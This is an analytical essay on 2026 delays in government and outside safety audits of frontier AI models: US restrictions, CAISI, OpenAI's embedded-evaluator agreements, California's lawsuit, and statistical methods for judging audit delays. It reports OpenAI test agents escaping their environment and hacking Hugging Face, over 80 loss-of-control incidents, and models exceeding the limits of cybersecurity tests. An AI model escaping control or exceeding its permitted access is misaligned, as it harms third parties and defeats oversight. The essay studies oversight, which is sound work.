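In June 2026, developers had to wait because the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials were worried about the new models' ability to find software flaws. The main events overlapped with upheaval at CAISI, the government's testing centre.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
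|---|---|
| April | The Commerce Department replaces its first choice to lead CAISI, Collin Burns, with Chris Fall |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced AI models |
| June | The government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 26 June | The press reports that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing its findings |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
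| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 20 July | The press reports that Fall has resigned |

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the executive order's testing was voluntary in name but in practice required developers to get permission. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get it. He added that CAISI's staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the period and could not even communicate with other agencies.

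Ball opens his essay by saying that nothing in it is "an official or unofficial view of OpenAI". The disclaimer implies that he has a tie to the company, which was losing sales because of the restrictions, so his claims need support from other sources.

His claim about the criteria is well supported. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had announced a plan to evaluate new models but had not explained how the process would work. The executive order gave officials until August to set up a classified process for assessing models' cyber skills. The government was therefore restricting models before it had decided how to judge them.

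Ball went further and predicted that the government would answer "no" to every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. This was too pessimistic, as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public less than two weeks after the limited launch. Officials could evidently be satisfied without a published standard. But when they decide case by case, the next developer has little idea how long it will wait.

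The stop-work order is much less certain. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order. That would stop publication but not testing. On 26 June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior officials about the same news reports, but his letter doesn't confirm them.

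CAISI was working by early July, whether or not it had stopped earlier. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said that CAISI had carried out the extra testing of GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Later that month, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber skills of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. A stop-work order could still have applied earlier in the spring, or to only some of the staff. Ball passed on a report of such an order, but no official document or named witness has confirmed it.

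An order to stop work would immediately create a shortage of government testers, and developers would wait longer for a decision. Under an order to stop publishing, CAISI could still finish every test on time, but the public would not learn the results. If the Journal's sources were right, somebody in government chose to delay publication. The reason given, that a new process was being set up, could be sincere, and nobody has shown that the unpublished findings were embarrassing.

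Changes of leadership may also have slowed CAISI. Ball says that officials fired Burns within days of hiring him, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, says it happened four days into the job. Khanna writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Fall took the job and had left by late July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the head of CAISI's parent agency then became CAISI's acting director.

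An agency with three leaders in about three months could easily fall behind without anyone wanting slow audits. But the government chose to make at least the first leadership change, so any delays from that change would have been avoidable.

OpenAI and the White House disagree about who was holding up GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited release at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. In a split clock, which assigns each day of delay to the party responsible, OpenAI would assign the 13 days between the two releases to the government, and the White House would assign them to OpenAI.

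OpenAI's version is easier to believe. The company had no obvious reason to keep its best model from paying customers, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Axios reports that the government approved the companies that got early access, although OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part. The White House is right that the executive order bars mandatory licensing, but a company can find a request hard to refuse even if it has no legal force.

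Some of those 13 days were useful, since outside testers were still looking for weaknesses. Ball accepts that the government's security concerns were serious, but points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so every week of waiting is expensive. Without criteria, nobody can say on which day the necessary testing ended. Nothing public suggests that officials wanted the tests themselves to be slow.

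It is even harder to tell whether the restrictions on Anthropic amounted to an audit delay. Axios reports that the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. DW describes a White House order to suspend the models and says the government later eased the restrictions. Neither account names a test that Anthropic had to pass before the models could return. If there was no such test, a government decision held up the models rather than a late audit.

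## What delayed outside assessment at OpenAI in 2026?

The outsiders who tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked towards a launch date. Later in 2026, assessors began to examine OpenAI itself, including how its models behaved during training and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. This work wasn't tied to a launch, so it is harder to say when any of it was late.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The table lists the main events that followed.

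| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July to 11 August | METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents |
| August | Three outside researchers publish their findings on the Hugging Face breach |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledges employee-like access for outside evaluators |
| October | OpenAI dismisses three employees who worked on safety |
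| 22 October | METR and Redwood publish a summary of their review |
| 13 November | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, announces an agreement with OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire |
| Early December | Transluce's six weeks of access are due to begin |

### Six days to investigate a breach

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the breach. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days at OpenAI's offices at first, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, that they could not query the main model involved in the breach, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

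Three people spent six days on site, which gave them at most 18 working days in total. They had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

More researchers or more days would have helped, but only OpenAI could offer more days. It later tripled its first offer of two days, so that limit was probably not a firm security requirement.

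The researchers could not query the model, so they could only study records of what it had done, not test whether it would do the same again. A staff shortage can't explain this lack of access. OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep outsiders away from a model that had just broken out of a test.

The investigation was not late, as its findings came out in August, soon after the breach. A list of dates would make OpenAI look prompt and cooperative, but it would not show the limits on the investigation, which appear only in its terms.

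### A 72-day wait for a summary

METR and Redwood's review of the monitoring system took 22 days, and the public could first read about it 72 days later. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not disclose what it had redacted on their own.

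Part of the wait has innocent explanations. The researchers had to write a long report. They had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, and describing those before OpenAI fixed them would have helped attackers. METR's small staff was also investigating the Hugging Face breach that summer.

The dates on which OpenAI received the full report and finished its repairs would show how much of the wait these reasons explain. Suppose it received the report on 1 September and finished the repairs on 20 September. Writing the report would then account for 21 days and security work for 19, leaving 32 days that would need another explanation, such as a disagreement over the summary's wording. If the repairs instead lasted until 20 October, security work would explain almost all of the wait after the report arrived.

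The rule on redactions makes the wait harder to judge. METR told readers of its GPT-5 report what kinds of material it had left out, but it could not do that on its own authority here, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI spent those weeks removing a few technical details or something important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### From the pledge to the agreements

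Altman made his pledge after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* describes it as a pledge of "employee-like access" to internal company systems and mentions no deadline.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained that month why such access mattered. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might also do harm while only its developer is using it, long before release. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which Apollo published the next day, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had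 little effect on decisions.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (2026) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

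The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because an employee who tells an evaluator too much may well break a rule on sensitive information. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, the public would need to know what the employees shared and what the rules allowed.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make later assessments less informative. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He was in dispute with OpenAI and was relaying what others had told him, but employees often speak less freely after a colleague is dismissed. An assessor would learn less from interviews even if OpenAI kept to every term of its agreement.

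Balesni, quoted by thezvi, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements to their access and scope. He said he asked colleagues why these conversations were necessary after Altman's public promise, and "nobody had a good answer".

OpenAI responded to the dispute by saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" and would announce details in the coming weeks. It announced them on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge. Transluce had announced its own agreement three days earlier, so at least one set of terms was settled by day 62.

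### What the four agreements allow

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four assessors with different tasks. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with information from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

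| Assessor | Duration | Scope | Access to staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Employees selected by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others | Two public reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
| METR | No period in OpenAI's summary | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not among the kinds of access OpenAI lists for METR | Findings can appear after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
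| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers approved by OpenAI | A public report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | No period in OpenAI's summary | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons published as the work progresses |

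Apollo will have far more time than the investigators had in the summer. Its six people will have about 500 working days between them over four months, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

Some publication terms have also improved. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treated the terms as confidential. Transluce has now published its main terms and has editorial control over its report. The report will list the access Transluce requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

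The four assessors still have much less access than an employee, as Transluce acknowledges in its announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

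The scope of METR's assessment was also narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such assessments, and METR had asked to study incidents inside the company. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

The public may learn the least from Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire could find a problem during training and help fix it within a day, but the public might not learn about it until months later, if at all.

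OpenAI therefore took 65 days to agree to something narrower than it had promised, and the wait for employee-like access was still not over on 16 November.

### How a finding can stall without a missed deadline

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

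Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a team switched off a safety monitor for a week in May. The engineer is not on OpenAI's approved list, so Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with the engineer. The engineer may then decide to keep quiet. If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI can decline.

Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records instead. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, and those periods might not include May. If they don't, the report would come out on schedule with a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm an employee's statement. A reader could not tell whether OpenAI was hiding something or the engineer was mistaken.

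A narrow scope can prevent a finding at an even earlier stage. If METR is examining one training run and the worst behaviour happened in another, METR won't find that behaviour even if everyone meets their deadlines. METR can choose its own priorities within the run, but it can't study other runs without permission.

Waiting for decisions on requests for more access can also use up much of a short assessment. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce makes a request at the end of its second week, and the first answer and both appeals take a week each, it will have only one week left to use the access, even if the committee approves it.

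The rule on internal-only models could hold back a finding for longer. In the 2025 contract excerpts, a model counted as non-public until OpenAI released it to the general public, and a tester needed special permission to publish results before then. If Transluce's agreement works the same way, results on a model that OpenAI never releases may never become public.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders would particularly want to know about a model that a company considers too risky to release. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted, so people with some power over OpenAI should at least be able to act on them.

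### OpenAI's reasons for limiting access

OpenAI has a serious security argument for limiting outside access. Cybersecurity tests sometimes use models with weakened safeguards, and giving more outsiders access to those models can create new risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of a cybersecurity test.

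After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also restructured its research systems, cut its training clusters off from the internet and began monitoring all internal use of models with tools. Engineers busy with this work could not also prepare accounts and equipment for outside assessors, which would be a real capacity limit.

AI companies also worry that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. This is plausible, since METR deals with several competing developers. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period that kept an assessor away from a competitor for several months would protect trade secrets, but it would also remove a specialist from a small workforce.

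OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Anthropic, a competitor with no reason to make excuses for OpenAI, had also written that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Four assessors and a developer working out such rules for the first time could easily need several weeks.

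There is also some evidence that OpenAI means to go further. It and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, though the details are not final. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things the assessors have learned informally.

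Security is a good reason for OpenAI to make visitors use its own devices, and confidentiality is a good reason to check a report before publication. But neither fully explains why METR's first assessment covers one training run and not the incidents METR asked about. If OpenAI trusts a researcher with a training run's records, it could presumably let them read an incident report too.

A lawsuit may have given OpenAI another reason for caution. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week as the announcement. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". An outside report on those incidents could become evidence against OpenAI, so its lawyers might want to narrow the scope of an assessment even if the company had told its safety staff everything. Nothing public shows that the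 lawsuit affected METR's agreement.

Developers and auditors can negotiate partial access. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing it could use. When the auditor was measuring whether a model treated two groups equally, more queries and computing helped more than greater access to the internals. In that kind of audit, a developer that can't share its model's internals could offer more queries and computing instead, and might reach an agreement sooner.

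The trade worked less well when the auditor had to detect manipulation, in which a developer passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Being able to see inside the model was decisive there. Most of the models in the study were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to a system like OpenAI's. But they suggest that an assessor who has to rely on material chosen by the developer can't always make up for that limitation by testing more.

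### Anthropic's progress on the same promise

In September, the month it made its pledge, Anthropic chose Accenture to supply its first embedded assessors. They were to come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and judge whether models behave in line with human values. OpenAI did not name its assessors until November.

The comparison probably makes Anthropic look better than it should. Anthropic chose when to make its pledge and could have arranged a partner beforehand, while Altman was responding to a rival. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, and a consultancy with a paying client may bargain less over publication rights than a nonprofit such as Transluce, which is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace.

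Anthropic was no further ahead with the nonprofits in mid-October. CNBC reported then that it was still in discussions with METR and others about trying out "elements" of embedded evaluation, which those groups would pay for themselves. METR had already tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside earlier in the year. Since the two still needed more than a month despite that experience, OpenAI's 65 days look less unusual.

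METR was therefore discussing assessments with both companies that autumn. It had plenty of money by then, but its managers may have been too busy to respond quickly to each draft agreement. Outsiders would need the dates of the drafts to know whether this slowed either agreement.

### What accounts for the 65 days?

Negotiation is the best-supported explanation for part of the delay. Balesni and OpenAI disagree about much else, but both described talks still going on in October. METR's second assessment shows that the two sides had not settled everything by 16 November.

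Either side could have been slow during the negotiation. If, for example, OpenAI took three weeks to answer a draft and METR took two days, OpenAI caused most of the wait. If METR kept asking for terms that OpenAI had already refused, responsibility is harder to divide. To show how long each side held the contract, they would need to publish only the date each draft was sent and who sent it, not the drafts themselves.

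Security work probably took some of the 65 days, but no public date connects OpenAI's rebuilding to any of the four agreements. The summer review is evidence against a long security delay, because OpenAI let METR and Redwood start on 21 July, the same month as the breach, when its security staff must have been under great pressure. OpenAI could reply that two visitors for three weeks are much easier to supervise than four organisations, one of which is sending six people for four months.

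The evidence for a shortage of assessors is weaker. Apollo wrote in late September that it had spent a couple of months preparing for embedded work, so it was probably not starting to look for staff when the talks began. A shortage would also tend to delay some assessors more than others, and OpenAI announced all four together. But the joint announcement would have hidden any difference if, for example, Apollo had been ready in early October and METR only in mid-November.

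Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI prolonged the talks to hide a known problem. Altman had set no deadline, so the company did not miss an agreed date, but it controlled most of the terms still unsettled.

When Transluce made its announcement, its first day of access was still at least two weeks away. OpenAI had to approve each team member before the pilot began and was also supplying the devices and workspace. OpenAI was responsible for those steps, but Transluce may have needed the time to free its staff from other work.

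The assessments will take much longer than the negotiations did. Transluce's six-week assessment will run into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month assessment can't end before mid-March. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which was online by 3 December, refers to the company's recent system cards for a newer model, GPT-6.2. Those cards can't include the final results of either pilot, whatever other outside testing they describe. Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to wait for Transluce's report before releasing another model.

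## What evidence can outsiders gather, and how much does it prove?

Nobody outside the talks can tell how many of OpenAI's 65 days were spent waiting for the company and how many for its assessors, because neither side has published the dates of the drafts. Journalists, researchers and legislators often lack such information and have to rely on records made for other purposes. Most of these records help answer only some of the five questions to ask about a late audit: whether it was late, who everyone was waiting for, whether the delay was avoidable, whether that party intended the delay, and whether the delay hid a known problem.

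### What the public record contains

| Evidence | What it can help answer | How it can mislead | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access dates in system cards and auditors' reports | Whether the audit was late, and who was holding it up | The auditor may have had the wrong version, or may not have tested every day | The developer, and the auditor if it writes its own report |
| Stated limitations and notes on publication review | Who was holding it up, and sometimes whether the delay was avoidable | Polite wording can leave out the cause | The developer through its review, or the auditor |
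| Company survey answers | Roughly whether the audit was short | Broad categories hide large differences | The developer |
| The auditor's other work in the same weeks | Whether the auditor could have started sooner | Reports appear long after the work, and specialists can't replace each other | The auditor and its other clients |
| Release dates | Whether the audit was late, with a hint about motive | A model can have several releases | The developer, for use inside the company |
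| Staff testimony | Intent and knowledge | A witness may have a grievance or know only part of the story | The employee, or the developer through confidentiality agreements |
| Court and regulatory records | All five questions | A complaint gives one side's allegations | The parties by settling, or a judge by sealing documents |

A dated log is the best record of access. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that it sent OpenAI its checklist on 5 November 2025 and got answers to the most critical parts on 10 November. METR may have lost no time during those five days, because it also had a model to test while it waited. A journalist could defend saying that METR had two weeks, ten days or about two days. METR describes the whole evaluation as taking two weeks, the log's first and last entries are ten days apart, and METR had about two days between the warning about a bug and its preliminary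 report.

The length of testers' access to a model doesn't show how much time they spent testing it. According to miclchen, CAISI had a one-week window with Claude Opus 4.5 that included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, or attacks meant to expose a model's weaknesses. Outsiders don't know what filled the rest of the week. For GPT-4o, red-teamers had access from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so about six weeks of that access came after release.

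Researchers should also save a copy of each system card, because developers revise them and a later version may omit a sentence that revealed a delay. OpenAI added material to the GPT-5.5 card a day after publishing it, and said in the GPT-5.6 preview card that it planned a new version for the wide release.

A report without complaints is weak evidence that the auditor had none. METR explained in a footnote to its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. METR still warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". It also did not independently verify OpenAI's answers to the checklist.

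Lists of the access an auditor received help readers spot what it didn't get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. If the next report lacked one of these, a reader would know what to ask about. But the list has no dates, so readers can't tell from it whether METR got access on time.

Surveys make companies answer the same questions, but often in broad categories. The Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" in answers that discussed its o3 model. That category covers anything from 15 to 21 days, so it fits both OpenAI's statement that the o3 test lasted 15 days and METR's that it lasted three weeks. An answer about the longest access also doesn't show how little time other evaluators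 had.

Other answers to the survey were harder still to check. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported that outsiders had tested its model, but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. Without names, nobody can ask the testers whether they started on time or whether they started at all. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests before release, so there was no audit to check for delay.

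An auditor's other work can help outsiders check a claim that it was too busy. METR lists a set of risk assessments from August to October 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September. Both overlapped with OpenAI's talks with its assessors, which makes it more plausible that METR was slow to answer drafts. But the list also suggests that METR could staff an evaluation that September when a developer gave it access. Outsiders can't choose between these readings without knowing whether OpenAI's assessment required the same people.

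Outsiders can usually see when a model is released, but the developer may have been using it internally long before then. When METR forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become, it allowed for OpenAI using similarly capable models 60 days before the public did. METR chose that figure itself and later received confidential information on the subject. Outsiders don't have that information, so they can't tell when an audit of a model already in internal use became late.

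Employees are the most likely source of evidence about intent, because few people write down that they are stalling an auditor. But employees can misread what they see. An engineer who notices an unanswered request may not know that a lawyer is working on it. Legislators can call witnesses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have already told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. A committee could ask the same witnesses when they got access.

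### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can force a company to produce documents that it would not give a journalist. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit is about the safety of OpenAI's testing rather than a late audit, but the two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI withheld information.

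The state's investigation was still at an early stage. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), Bonta's office announced that it had demanded more information from OpenAI the day before, and it invited anyone who knew about similar incidents to come forward. *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News) dates Bonta's statement to a Wednesday, which was 30 September, so OpenAI received the subpoena on 29 September, 48 days before the suit. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) puts the subpoena in October, a small error that would matter to anyone counting the days of a delay.

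The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with only public material, including its own blog posts, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said it didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions".

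OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had not stonewalled and had briefed the office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major developer had found (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

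Both accounts of the investigation could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings and few documents. Companies also often hand over documents in batches, so having produced only a few after seven weeks would not prove obstruction. The subpoenas, OpenAI's replies and the letters between the lawyers would settle much of the argument. The state says everyone was waiting for OpenAI, but it's unclear how much of the wait OpenAI could have avoided.

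According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The International Business Times UK notes that these were incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Volunteering the figure suggests that OpenAI was not trying to withhold everything from the state, but it could have given the total to avoid describing each case.

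The complaint is less definite about what OpenAI knew before the attack, alleging that it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI would have known of a problem it could conceal only if it ignored the signs. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them.

The case may produce better evidence than the complaint. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could give "a fuller accounting" of what happened. A settlement could end the case before the public sees any of that evidence. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records, which would keep them available for later cases. If those records include messages to the outside investigators, they might show why OpenAI at first offered only two days on site.

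Timing can also mislead. OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on the day California sued, but the suit can't have prompted the agreement with Transluce, which Transluce had published three days earlier. ITPro describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure, and that may be true of the programme as a whole.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. If auditors complain about access in 60% of deliberate delays and 10% of other delays, a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of deliberate delay. Evidence that nearly always accompanies deliberate delay proves little if it nearly always accompanies other delays too.

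All the numbers in the table are invented. It starts with 10,000 late audits, 10% of them deliberately delayed. Each later row keeps only the audits that also have the next piece of evidence.

| Evidence so far | Deliberate delays | Other delays | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Share that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audit is late | 1,000 | 9,000 | | 10% |
| The wait was long | 600 | 3,600 | 1.5 | 14% |
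| The auditor states that its team stood ready without access | 360 | 360 | 6 | 50% |
| The developer released the model during the wait | 288 | 144 | 2 | 67% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.5, 6 and 2 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance.

The long wait is weak evidence of deliberate delay because honest queues and serious findings that need checking also cause long waits. The auditor's statement is much stronger evidence because a shortage of auditors would rarely leave a team idle. But it doesn't rule out a staff shortage at the developer. Suppose that half of the 3,600 other long delays come from the auditor's side and half from the developer's, and that auditors make such statements in 2% of the first group and 18% of the second. Auditors would then make such statements in 360 of these delays, 324 of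 which come from the developer's side. The next step would therefore be to investigate how many people the developer had preparing access and what else they were doing.

An auditor's silence is harder to interpret. In the example, 40% of auditors facing deliberate delay don't say they are ready, compared with 90% of other auditors, so silence would lower the chance of deliberate delay from 14% to 7%. But if confidentiality terms prevent nine-tenths of the statements auditors would otherwise make, those figures become 94% and 99%, and the chance stays at almost 14%. Silence is then very weak evidence of an honest delay, but a statement made despite the terms is still six times as likely if the delay is deliberate.

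The conclusion depends as much on the starting estimate as on the evidence. Together, the three ratios multiply the odds that a delay is deliberate by 18. Someone who starts by thinking that 2% of late audits are deliberate ends with a 27% probability that this one is, while someone who starts at 30% ends at 89%, even if they agree about all the evidence. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many late AI audits are deliberate, so the calculation should include several starting estimates.

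### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. If an auditor's team was ready for a month without access, the wait was necessarily long. When a developer has fixed its launch date in advance, a long wait will often run past that date, whatever caused the wait. If the long wait adds nothing to the auditor's statement and the release adds a ratio of only 1.2, the result is 44% rather than 67%.

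News reports can overlap in the same way. The Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press and CyberScoop all reported California's allegations from the same complaint, so their articles count as one source of evidence for obstruction. A reporter who had separately seen OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas would add new evidence.

Even a sound estimate of 67% would not mean that the developer was hiding a safety problem. A developer that kept auditors away to protect its launch date or prevent leaks about the model would produce the same three pieces of evidence. If a quarter of the 288 deliberate delays were meant to hide a safety problem, they would make up 72 of the 432 cases in the last row, or 17%.

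Evidence of concealment has to show that the developer knew of a problem and didn't just want to launch on time. For example, a developer might give auditors access within a week for each of its last four models, then stop answering them two days after a bad internal test. An outsider would need the date of that test, which usually only the developer has, so staff testimony and court records matter most for showing concealment.

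### Comparing many delays

Comparing several audits can reveal patterns that a single audit can't. If an auditor waits three weeks for access from one developer but only days from all the others, a shortage of staff at the auditor probably doesn't explain the delay. Outsiders can also compare how one developer treats different auditors. If it gives SecureBio access immediately but keeps Apollo Research waiting for a month, its engineers can evidently set up access, and an investigator should ask what was different about Apollo's request.

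Having only a few audits to compare limits what such comparisons can prove. Suppose an auditor records the number of days between having a team ready and getting usable access. The waits are 19, 24 and 31 days for three audits of developer A, all longer than the waits of 3, 6 and 11 days for three audits of other developers.

A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would produce so clear a split. If the developer made no difference, any three of the six waits would be equally likely to belong to A. There are 20 ways to choose three waits from six, and only one gives A the three longest. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in which A is slower, is 1/20, or 5%. With five audits in each group, there are 252 possible choices, so a complete split has a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.4%.

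A single exception weakens the result. If one of the other developers had kept the auditor waiting 20 days, just longer than A's shortest wait, instead of 11, the p-value with three audits in each group would double from 5% to 10%.

The 5% is the chance of seeing such a split if the wait did not depend on the developer, not the chance that A is innocent. A may well be slower only because it has fewer security engineers. A journalist who searches through many comparisons will also find splits by luck. Even if every developer is equally prompt, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons of this size will show a complete split in the suspected direction.

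The test also assumes that the audits are alike. If A sends an auditor new kinds of models without filters while its competitors send small updates, A's audits will take longer for legitimate reasons. The investigator can pair each of A's audits with a similar one from another developer, matching new models with new models and updates with updates. With three pairs, there are only eight ways to swap the companies within pairs, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/8; with five pairs, it is 1/32. Matching makes the comparison fairer but requires more audits to reach the same confidence.

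One event can also delay several audits. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rebuilt parts of its research systems. If that work held up three auditors, their waits would be roughly one piece of evidence about OpenAI, but the permutation test would count them as three and make the result look stronger than it was.

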